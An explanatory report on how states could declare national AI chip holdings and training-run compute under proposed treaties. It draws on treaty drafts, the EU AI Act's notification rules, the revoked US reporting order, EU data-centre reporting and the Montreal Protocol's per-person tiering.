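# Self-reporting of national compute holdings and training runs under an AI treaty

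## What an AI treaty would ask states to declare

In arms control and environmental law, a declaration is a formal report in which a state tells a treaty body what it holds or what it has done. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare chemical plants, and parties to the climate treaties declare greenhouse-gas emissions. Researchers have proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) under which states would declare their compute, which can mean either the hardware that runs AI or the amount of calculation done on it. A declaration would need figures for both the state's stock of AI chips and the size of every large training run. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

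A treaty could use these figures to sort states into tiers with different obligations. A country with a great many chips might have to admit inspectors, while a country with few would only file a form. Reclassification could be automatic, so that a state changes tiers when a figure crosses a set threshold, without a political vote. The ozone treaty has a rule of this kind, based on consumption per person. No AI treaty with compute tiers exists, and the available texts are drafts by researchers.

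Governments have not gone as far as researchers. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland. It asks UN member states to explore an institution that could enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", a test that concerns what models can do and does not mention chips. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. On 9 November the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. It calls verification urgent and promises common evaluation methods and incident reporting, but contains no duty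 to declare compute. The French group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China is listed as a signatory of either text. China has its own project, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed international compute proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and neither the September call nor the Paris text moves them beyond it.

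### Why compute is the thing to count

An AI model needs data, algorithms and chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that chips are the easiest of these to place under controls that other states can check, because they are physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm without removing the original. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the advantage of chips in the usual terms, calling compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

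Declarations are also easier to check because few companies can make the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspector who doubts a state's figure can therefore compare it with what the factories shipped, which should roughly match what the buyers declare.

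The other reason is that developers know before training how much computation they plan to use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather restrict models based on their abilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

Compute is only a proxy for ability, though, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, matching a model that took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^22 three years later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sorts AI systems rather than states into tiers, addresses this by treating training compute as "a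 floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a large run can push a system into a stricter tier but a small run cannot keep it out of one. A treaty that ranked states by compute alone would have no such safeguard. A country could keep the same chips for three years, declare the same figure throughout, and be able to train far more capable models by the end.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed an international registry of AI chips among its options, along with a requirement that cloud providers and AI developers report training compute. Some national laws already put reporting duties on companies. Under a treaty, the state would also have to collect companies' figures, add them up and vouch for the total.

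### From chips to operations

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little, so the drafts convert stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses 16 bits for each number (fewer bits allow more speed).

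Training runs come in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is the total number of them. The link between the two quantities is a multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Scher and colleagues give the example of 16 H100s at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit precision. An H100 in that mode peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them peak at 3.17 × 10^16 and achieve half that, 1.58 × 10^16. Over 7.3 days, or about 631,000 seconds, they perform about 10^22 FLOP. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

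A larger stock of chips shortens these times. Ten thousand H100s at 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation perform 10^24 operations in about 56 hours. A declared stock therefore shows how much computation a state could do, but almost nothing about what it ran last week, so a treaty that covers training would ask states to declare both their stock and the computation they used.

Utilisation is the hardest part of the formula to verify. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days at 16-bit precision, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation and 9 × 10^24 at 35 percent. A threshold of 10^25, which recurs in the proposals, falls between the two, and the run crosses it at 39 percent. An inspector can count the chips and check how long the run lasted, but the utilisation rate comes from the operator's logs. A developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount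 of training data, but those figures come from its own records too.

A treaty would also need to define FLOP, because proposals count it differently. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers do most large-scale training at lower precision, so a literal reading of that definition would exclude most of the training the treaty is meant to cover.

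### What the drafts require

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States contains the fullest set of reporting duties. It would create a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility that the state has declared.

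Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state submits a register of these clusters. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state updates it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, the state must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The state also reports any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

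Scher and colleagues back all of this paperwork with direct checks. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve a monitored run in writing, and declared facilities accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. In the draft's commentary, they warn that if submitting chips were voluntary, some actors would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was holding chips back. The precedents they cite for declarations also come from treaties with hard limits. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships, and the START I nuclear treaty of 1991 provided for the exchange of coordinates for all declared strategic arms.

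Miotti's earlier draft has a much less detailed clause. Article V commits each state to "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. The draft does not define "large concentrations". "Advanced hardware" means chips that can be used to build AI systems above 10^21 FLOP, the draft's lower threshold. This definition excludes little, since a single H100 at half its peak speed reaches that threshold in about 23 days if 16-bit operations count. The clause covers chips and their locations but does not require states to declare individual training runs. Under the clause, self-reporting must allow inspectors to verify the hardware in declared facilities and detect undeclared ones, but the protocol for independent investigators is left to later negotiation.

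Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on compute use. In the scheme they derive from this literature, states bring most existing hardware under control by declaring it when they join, and detection is used for the rest.

### What the form has to settle

**Territory or owner.** An American company's data centre in the Gulf could be declared by the host state or by the United States. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, which in practice points to the host. This is hard to avoid for inspection, because the host controls access to the site. But one foreign-owned site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then lift a small country into the top tier even though its own companies and ministries control none of the chips. Counting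 by owner would avoid that, and outsiders can currently check ownership better than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 percent, to an owning company. The facilities it had located housed only 15 percent of the chips, though it had searched only for large ones. A form could ask for both figures, but the treaty would then have to specify which one decides the tier.

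When a company from one country trains a model on chips that it rents in another, the chips appear on the host country's register, but it is less clear which country should report the training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could mean the country where the developer is based or the one where the data centre is located. Both might report the run, or each might leave it to the other. States outside the agreement could still rent chips inside it, under monitoring, though the commentary mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

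**Military systems.** Neither draft exempts military systems. Miotti's ban covers both civilian and military development. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so they offer a compromise that gives sensitive sites more automated checks and foreign inspectors less access. They concede that different rules for different sites could look unfair. The compromise has a clear merit for a tier system because it keeps these sites' chips in the total. A full exemption would leave an unknown number of chips out of the stock figure, probably more for the major military powers than for other states.

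**Runs across several sites.** Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to perform workloads together. This definition covers a run that spans two buildings. If a run spans two countries, the form has to require a single total and name the state that reports it, because two partial figures could each fall below a threshold that the whole run exceeds. The draft's article on restricted research offers a model, since it holds every state involved responsible. The commentary's example is a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Harack and colleagues think it prudent to assume that training across scattered data centres will soon lose little efficiency, so runs that span countries may not remain rare.

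**Training after the first run.** Developers keep training a model after its initial run, to improve its reasoning or adapt it to a task. Scher and colleagues' definition covers all of this later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They add a separate ban on later training, set at 10^23 FLOP and aimed at models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone could download many of them, so a treaty can no longer prevent their use, but it could still prevent large modifications. These limits apply to each run separately, so a declaration form would need its own rule on whether to count successive runs on one model together.

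**The reporting date.** If a state's stock of chips doubles every year, a register that is 90 days old understates the stock by about 16 percent, and one that is a year old understates it by half, even if the declaration was accurate when made. Growth is also uneven. A large data centre can bring tens of thousands of chips into service within one quarter, so a state could spend most of a year in the wrong tier if its tier were set only once a year, in January.

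### Thresholds for runs, tiers for states

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set numerical thresholds, which apply to training runs and computing speed. The bans on training start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two proposals also prohibit hardware above a certain speed, 10^19 operations per second in one and 10^20 in the other, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. None of the eight sorts states into tiers by declared compute.

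Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state's standing depends on whether it is a party and whether it sits on the Executive Council. Non-parties face a presumption of denial when they try to buy AI chips. The United States and China hold the first Council seats, each with a veto. The commentary also suggests a staggered start based on the size of data centres rather than the rank of states. Those above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise ties its compute-based rules to training runs, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the title uses as a model, does divide states into two classes with different duties. But it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967,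 so no later declaration can change a country's class.

State tiers are therefore extrapolated from thresholds that were meant for individual training runs. A developer that overestimates a run and crosses 10^22 FLOP on paper faces some monitoring of one project. Crossing a tier line changes all of a state's obligations at once, perhaps for years, so a state has a stronger interest than a developer in the figure coming out low.

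Reclassifying countries automatically looks better than putting each change to a vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every proactive decision of the Executive Council needs consensus, so a vote to reclassify a country would fail if the United States or China objected, and neither would readily vote to move itself or a close ally into a tier with heavier obligations. A numerical rule avoids that bargaining, but it also removes an occasion to question whether the number is a good one. The same draft lets the head of the technical body change the FLOP thresholds and the cluster size immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. If tier thresholds worked the same way, a state could change tiers without buying or selling any chips.

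### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares three data centres with 40,000 H100-equivalents between them, and inspectors find exactly that. The declaration is correct, but if the state also has a fourth data centre, it is incomplete, and counting chips at the first three will not reveal this. Underreporting, which means declaring less than the true amount, can come from incorrect or missing entries, and it can be deliberate or a mistake.

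*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules from ruling out undeclared uses. It divides the second task into accounting for everything that known data centres do and establishing that no unknown ones exist. A state could therefore declare all its chips but omit some of its training runs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests making the first count of chips through self-reports and physical inspection, or through monitoring at chip factories. Cameras or other devices would then be used to make sure the chips stay in place. For training runs, the paper describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors test it, for instance by rerunning part of the work. The operator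 then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

That last step leaves little margin for error. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day reporting period, so the operator would have to account for more than 97 percent of them to rule out such a run. At a site ten times as large, the figure rises above 99.7 percent. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of verification to be difficult, and most of the tools they review still need years of development.

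Other states can check some of this without the declaring state's help. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence work to show a country's activity in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but they think outsiders cannot reliably learn in detail what the chips are calculating. Outsiders could therefore check a declared chip stock better than declared training runs, so a treaty that set tiers by training runs would depend far more on the state's cooperation than one that set them by chip stock.

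Even for stocks, outside checks work only above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. The estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. They write that where detection fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". A tier line at a few thousand H100-equivalents would be below the 10,000 mark, so the treaty body would have little besides a state's own declaration to tell which side of the line it was on.

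## Compute reporting under national law

Companies own most AI chips and carry out most large training runs, so a government filling in a treaty declaration today would depend on those companies' reports. The European Union (EU) requires developers to notify it of large training runs and collects data on the energy use of data centres, but neither scheme yields a count of AI chips. In 2023 the United States ordered companies to report training runs and large clusters, but it revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

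### Notification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, and the duties grow with compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These classes apply to models rather than states, but they are the closest that AI law comes to automatic reclassification, because the duties begin when training compute passes the threshold, without an official's decision.

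A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers usually learn this before they cross the threshold. They reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below it has to keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines do not list chip serial numbers, locations or operating logs as part of the notification.

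A treaty could not reuse these notifications as they are, because the duty to notify depends on where a model is offered, not where it is trained. A company that trains a model in Texas and offers it in Europe must notify the Commission, but a company that trains one in Sweden purely for research does not have to, since the Act's definition excludes models in research or development that have not reached the market. Under a treaty that assigns reporting by jurisdiction, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, the Commission's files would include many runs that no European state should declare and omit some that a European state should declare.

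### How developers estimate the figure

The guidelines describe two methods. The first is the multiplication of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation from the treaty drafts. The second starts from the design of the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training compute can be estimated at roughly six operations per parameter for each training token, where tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. About two of the six operations occur in the forward pass through the model, and about four in the backward pass, when the training program calculates how to change the parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate works for dense models,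 in which every parameter is used to process every token.

The two methods draw on different records, so a reviewer who had both results could compare them. But developers may use either method or another one, and the guidelines do not call for a second estimate.

The Commission wants a cumulative figure that covers the first training run and any later training by the same developer. The treaty drafts leave open whether later training counts. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute behind all 100 counts. Tests of the finished model do not count, nor do failed experiments that were useful only for what the staff learned from them. The guidelines also exclude the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have a low figure even though its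 abilities come largely from a run far above the threshold. Every operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so a treaty that adopted Miotti's 32-bit definition could not use the European totals without recalculating them.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. This margin is sensible for a forecast but wide for deciding whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may use 1.04 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold, and need not notify unless it discovers the error. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could fall on either side of the threshold.

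When a state adds up its companies' figures, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Suppose ten companies each report a run of similar size and each is off by 30 percent. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the total will typically be off by around 10 percent. If all ten companies choose assumptions that lower their figures, nothing cancels, and the true total is 30 percent above the declared one. Companies that want to avoid the duties above 10^25 FLOP have a reason to choose such assumptions, and each could do so while staying within the margin.

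### Appeals, exceptions and an ageing threshold

When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this without relying on safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also move a model that is below the threshold into the stricter class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

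State tiers could work in the same way. A state that entered a new tier would take on its duties at once and could contest the classification afterwards. This would soften the main weakness of an automatic rule, that the number may misrepresent the case. The arrangement works in the EU because the Commission decides alone. Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China vetoes, so an appeal by either country, or by a close ally, would be much harder to settle.

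The threshold has become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would grow 64-fold in three years, and a category meant for a few exceptional models would come to consist largely of ordinary ones.

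### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March 2026 an official at the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, said some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones were hesitant to share information. This is not encouraging for self-reporting, since the larger developers have the most compute to report, although the official was complaining about information in general, including summaries of training data, and not compute figures in particular.

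Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also cover false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A declaration system needs a penalty for bad answers most, but the Commission can impose one only if it notices that an answer is bad.

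The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, mainly those that had no informal contact with the office. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. The same issue describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. The AI Office has few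 staff for such work. Before its new powers took effect, it had just over 140 people, including just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe.

Outsiders have little evidence of how many developers comply. The European Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that the AI Office received information from developers during the first year, but does not give the number of notifications. *Article 52*, in the text published by the Commission, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Researchers could check such a list for missing models, but it would not include compute totals unless the Commission chose to add them.

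### The American order and what replaced it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the AI Act by covering hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. These reports would have given the government much of the information called for in the treaty drafts.

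The order defined a large cluster as a group of machines in one data centre with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a cluster at the cluster threshold, running at half its peak speed, would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. But the cluster threshold was far too high for a national inventory. At 16-bit precision, a company with ten data centres of 40,000 H100s each would have reported none of its 400,000 chips.

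In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports. Companies would have had to include activities planned for the following six months, and the network threshold would have risen to 300 gigabits per second. The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that a government can administer compute reporting, but concedes that nobody tested the reports' accuracy against companies determined to evade them. The first claim is a little generous because quarterly reporting never began, so there are no figures to show whether companies would have filed on time, used the same definitions or corrected their mistakes.

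The revocation ended the order's federal reporting duty. Export controls still restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, but they do not produce a register of the chips that stay in the United States. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the largest must also publish their safety plans. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold. As enacted, the Californian law does not require developers to report their training totals or list their chips. An American official completing a treaty declaration could learn from the law which companies count as frontier developers, but would have to ask those companies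 for that information.

### China

China's main registration scheme covers AI services rather than hardware. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules set no compute threshold, so they can cover a small model and leave out a very large one kept inside a laboratory.

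In October 2023 several government ministries set a target for national compute of more than 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10^20 operations per second) by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI. The ministries presumably collect figures to measure progress, and those figures could form the start of a declaration. A treaty body would still need to know the numerical precision used and which machines the figures cover, because the total does not show how many chips there are or where they are.

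### Europe's data-centre database

An EU energy directive provides the nearest thing to a test of compulsory hardware reporting. Since 2024, operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report to a European database. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, 500 kilowatts would power about 500 H100s, so the rule covers sites one-twentieth the size of those that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably. If operators complied, a register like this would cover much of the size range in which outside detection is unreliable.

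Most EU data centres that were required to report did not do so in the first round, which closed on 15 September 2024. About 770 sites reported, some 36 percent of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The 87 percent in that title covers only the sites that reported, which shows how easily a partial count can be mistaken for a total. Operators with good figures may have been more willing to report them.

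The number of replies does not show how much capacity went unreported. The 64 percent of sites that did not report could hold much less than 64 percent of the capacity if most are small, or they could include some of the largest. If they were typical, a state with 100,000 H100s would have declared 36,000. Operators probably had little reason to withhold their figures. The duty was new and a site's figures did not determine how strictly it was regulated, so unfamiliarity and neglect are likelier explanations than concealment. A treaty that attached heavier duties to higher figures would give operators more reason to withhold them. The EU may soon find out how much difference that makes, because the European Commission has been preparing a rating scheme and minimum performance standards for data centres.

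The reports that operators did submit are also a poor basis for counting chips. Operators report on the site, its energy and water use, its computing equipment and its data traffic. But EUDCA, an association of data-centre operators, notes that reporting on computing equipment is mandatory only for machines installed after 6 June 2024. A site equipped entirely with H100s in 2023 could omit all of them and still comply. The Uptime Institute (2025), a technical organisation for the industry, found several shortcomings in the reporting process and called for changes to the rules or the database.

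Energy use is the database's best substitute for a chip count, but only a rough one. A data centre that trains AI models can draw the same power as one that runs climate simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study measures how often power-based detection would mistake other work for AI training.

### What outsiders can trace

The best public measure of what can be known without declarations is the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten report. Epoch identified buildings by combining permits and company documents with satellite images. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the count, at least 12.7 million have a known owner but no identified address. A treaty body could use the ownership figures to challenge a large company's total, but it would struggle to determine which country should declare the chips.

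About 4.5 million chips have no traced owner. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China without naming the companies, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown ones. The untraced chips would fill 450 data centres of 10,000 chips each. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Epoch had only public information. But so many are untraced that a state could omit a tier's worth of hardware from its declaration without contradicting any public estimate.

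A government can do better than Epoch because it can compel companies to hand over their records. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours of use and the power draw for billing. In cooperative settings, software that reads such data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But billing records do not cover chips that a company runs for itself, and a customer who splits a training run among several providers will look smaller to each of them.

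## The ozone treaty's per-person limit, applied to reported figures

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, sorted states into two tiers using a number they reported about themselves, which no AI law yet does. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to give them up first. Developing countries that used little of them got ten more years and, under a 1990 amendment, money for the switch.

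### A line at 0.3 kilograms

*Article 5*, in the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, sets the limit at 0.3 kg per person per year. A developing country whose consumption of CFCs and halons was below that limit when it joined, or at any later time until 1 January 1999, could delay the treaty's cuts by ten years. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the declaration of a country without a CFC factory depended largely on customs records. The treaty also weights each chemical by its effect on ozone, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11, much as one fast chip can count as several H100s.

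A limit of 0.3 kg per person allows 300 tonnes for every million people. Malta had roughly 360,000 inhabitants in 1991, so its limit was about 108 tonnes. If it had recorded 100 tonnes of consumption, its figure would have been 0.28 kg per person, below the limit, but a single unrecorded shipment of 20 tonnes would have put the true figure at 0.33 kg. South Korea, with about 43 million people, had a limit near 13,000 tonnes, so the same shipment would barely have changed its per-person figure.

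A per-person limit suited a treaty concerned with fairness between rich and poor consumers. China could have used well over 300,000 tonnes a year and stayed below the limit. A compute treaty concerned with what a state could train would need national totals, because a country's population doesn't affect what its data centres can train.

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries below the limit for the extra cost of complying, and countries outside Article 5 finance the fund. A developing country above the limit therefore lost both the delay and its claim on the fund, and was also billed for contributions.

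Each new party had three months to report its consumption in a base year, which was 1986 for the first chemicals. After that, it reported each year's figure by the end of the following September. The parties ruled in Decision II/10 of 1990 that no country could receive Article 5 treatment until complete data showed that its consumption was below the per-person limit. In practice, the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, also kept a temporary list of countries that seemed to qualify based on partial data or information from other sources.

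### Nine countries above the line

In September 1993 the Secretariat reviewed the results in *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties*. Nine developing countries exceeded the per-person limit, and four of them had not reported their data. The Secretariat had classified those four using its own information.

| Country | Data by September 1993 | Contributions due, 1991–93 (US$) | Unpaid (US$) |
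|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | New figures, below the line | 69,428 | 69,428 |
| Malta | New figures, below the line | 28,052 | 0 |
| Cyprus | Above the line | 26,647 | 26,647 |
| Singapore | Above the line | 321,897 | 69,000 |
| South Korea | Above the line | 919,330 | 919,330 |
| Brunei | None | 14,127 | 14,127 |
| Kuwait | None | 286,549 | 286,549 |
| Saudi Arabia | None | 756,928 | 756,928 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | 559,999 | 559,999 |

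Jordan is missing from the table because its revised figures had already put it below the per-person limit. In June 1991 the Secretariat told the parties that Jordan's own data put it above the limit. Jordan said the data were wrong, and the parties gave it time to produce better figures. The Secretariat mentions no check on the revised figures in its account. Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were also told that month that they were above the limit. They did not dispute it and were added to the list of contributors.

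Bahrain's first report, from November 1990, showed 1986 consumption above the per-person limit. In February 1993, Bahrain corrected that figure and added data for 1991, which qualified it for Article 5. Five weeks later, Malta reported figures for four separate years, and those for 1991 and 1992 put it below the limit. Both countries submitted their 1991 data late, since it had been due in September 1992. In *Decision V/4*, adopted in November 1993, the parties reclassified both countries with effect from 1991 and confirmed six others as above the limit.

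None of this proves that any country deliberately misreported its figures. Bahrain's imports may actually have fallen between 1986 and 1991, although that would not explain why the 1986 figure needed correcting. The parties had no good way to tell whether the figures were accurate. Unlike the later Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the treaty had no reviewers with the power to replace a reported figure.

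The nine countries' contributions were small compared with the costs they might have claimed from the fund. They owed about $3.0 million for the three years and had paid less than a tenth of it. The four that had reported nothing owed more than half of the total and had paid none of it. The fund's staff estimated that ending consumption in the nine countries would cost about $450 million, and that closing South Korea's production would cost another $186 million. If all nine had moved below the per-person limit and claimed those costs, the claims would have been over 200 times the contributions they avoided.

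A country could also escape the stricter tier by obeying its rules. Countries above the limit had to end their use of halons by January 1994 and of most other listed chemicals by January 1996. A country that did so would soon fall below 0.3 kg per person and qualify for the tier that allowed a ten-year delay. The Secretariat asked the treaty's scientific advisers what would happen to the ozone layer if countries cut to just under the limit and then used the delay. An AI treaty whose top tier capped chip stocks would have the same defect, unless states kept their top-tier duties for some time after their stocks had fallen.

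### Correcting the data without changing the tier

In 1994, the parties adopted *Decision VI/5*, which prevents states from doing what Jordan had done. A state may correct its data for a given year, with a note explaining why, but the correction cannot change its classification for that year. The Secretariat had proposed much the same principle in 1993 and suggested treating Jordan as "the last exception".

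The obvious argument for the rule is that it stops a state from filing a figure, seeing the consequences, and then filing a more favorable one. It also makes corrections easier to believe. A state that gains nothing from an amendment has little reason to invent one, so the Secretariat can accept it for the sake of an accurate record. The rule also protects the other parties, because the fund could not collect Bahrain's share for 1993 from anyone else, and a contributor that left retroactively left the fund short.

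Under this rule, a country that makes an honest mistake has to live with the resulting classification even if it can prove the error. Countries with weak customs services are more likely to get their first count wrong. The harm is limited because the next year's figure can change the classification, and one year matters less in a phase-out that takes decades. A year would matter more for compute, because a state's stock of chips might double in that time.

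A more serious objection for an AI treaty is that the rule applies to figures that were too low as well as too high. The ozone disputes involved countries whose first figures were too high, to their own disadvantage, but with compute the worry is underreporting. Suppose the upper tier starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a state declares 8,000 two years in a row, then admits the true figure was 14,000. A rule copied from Decision VI/5 would let it keep the lighter tier for both years, whether or not the underreporting was deliberate.

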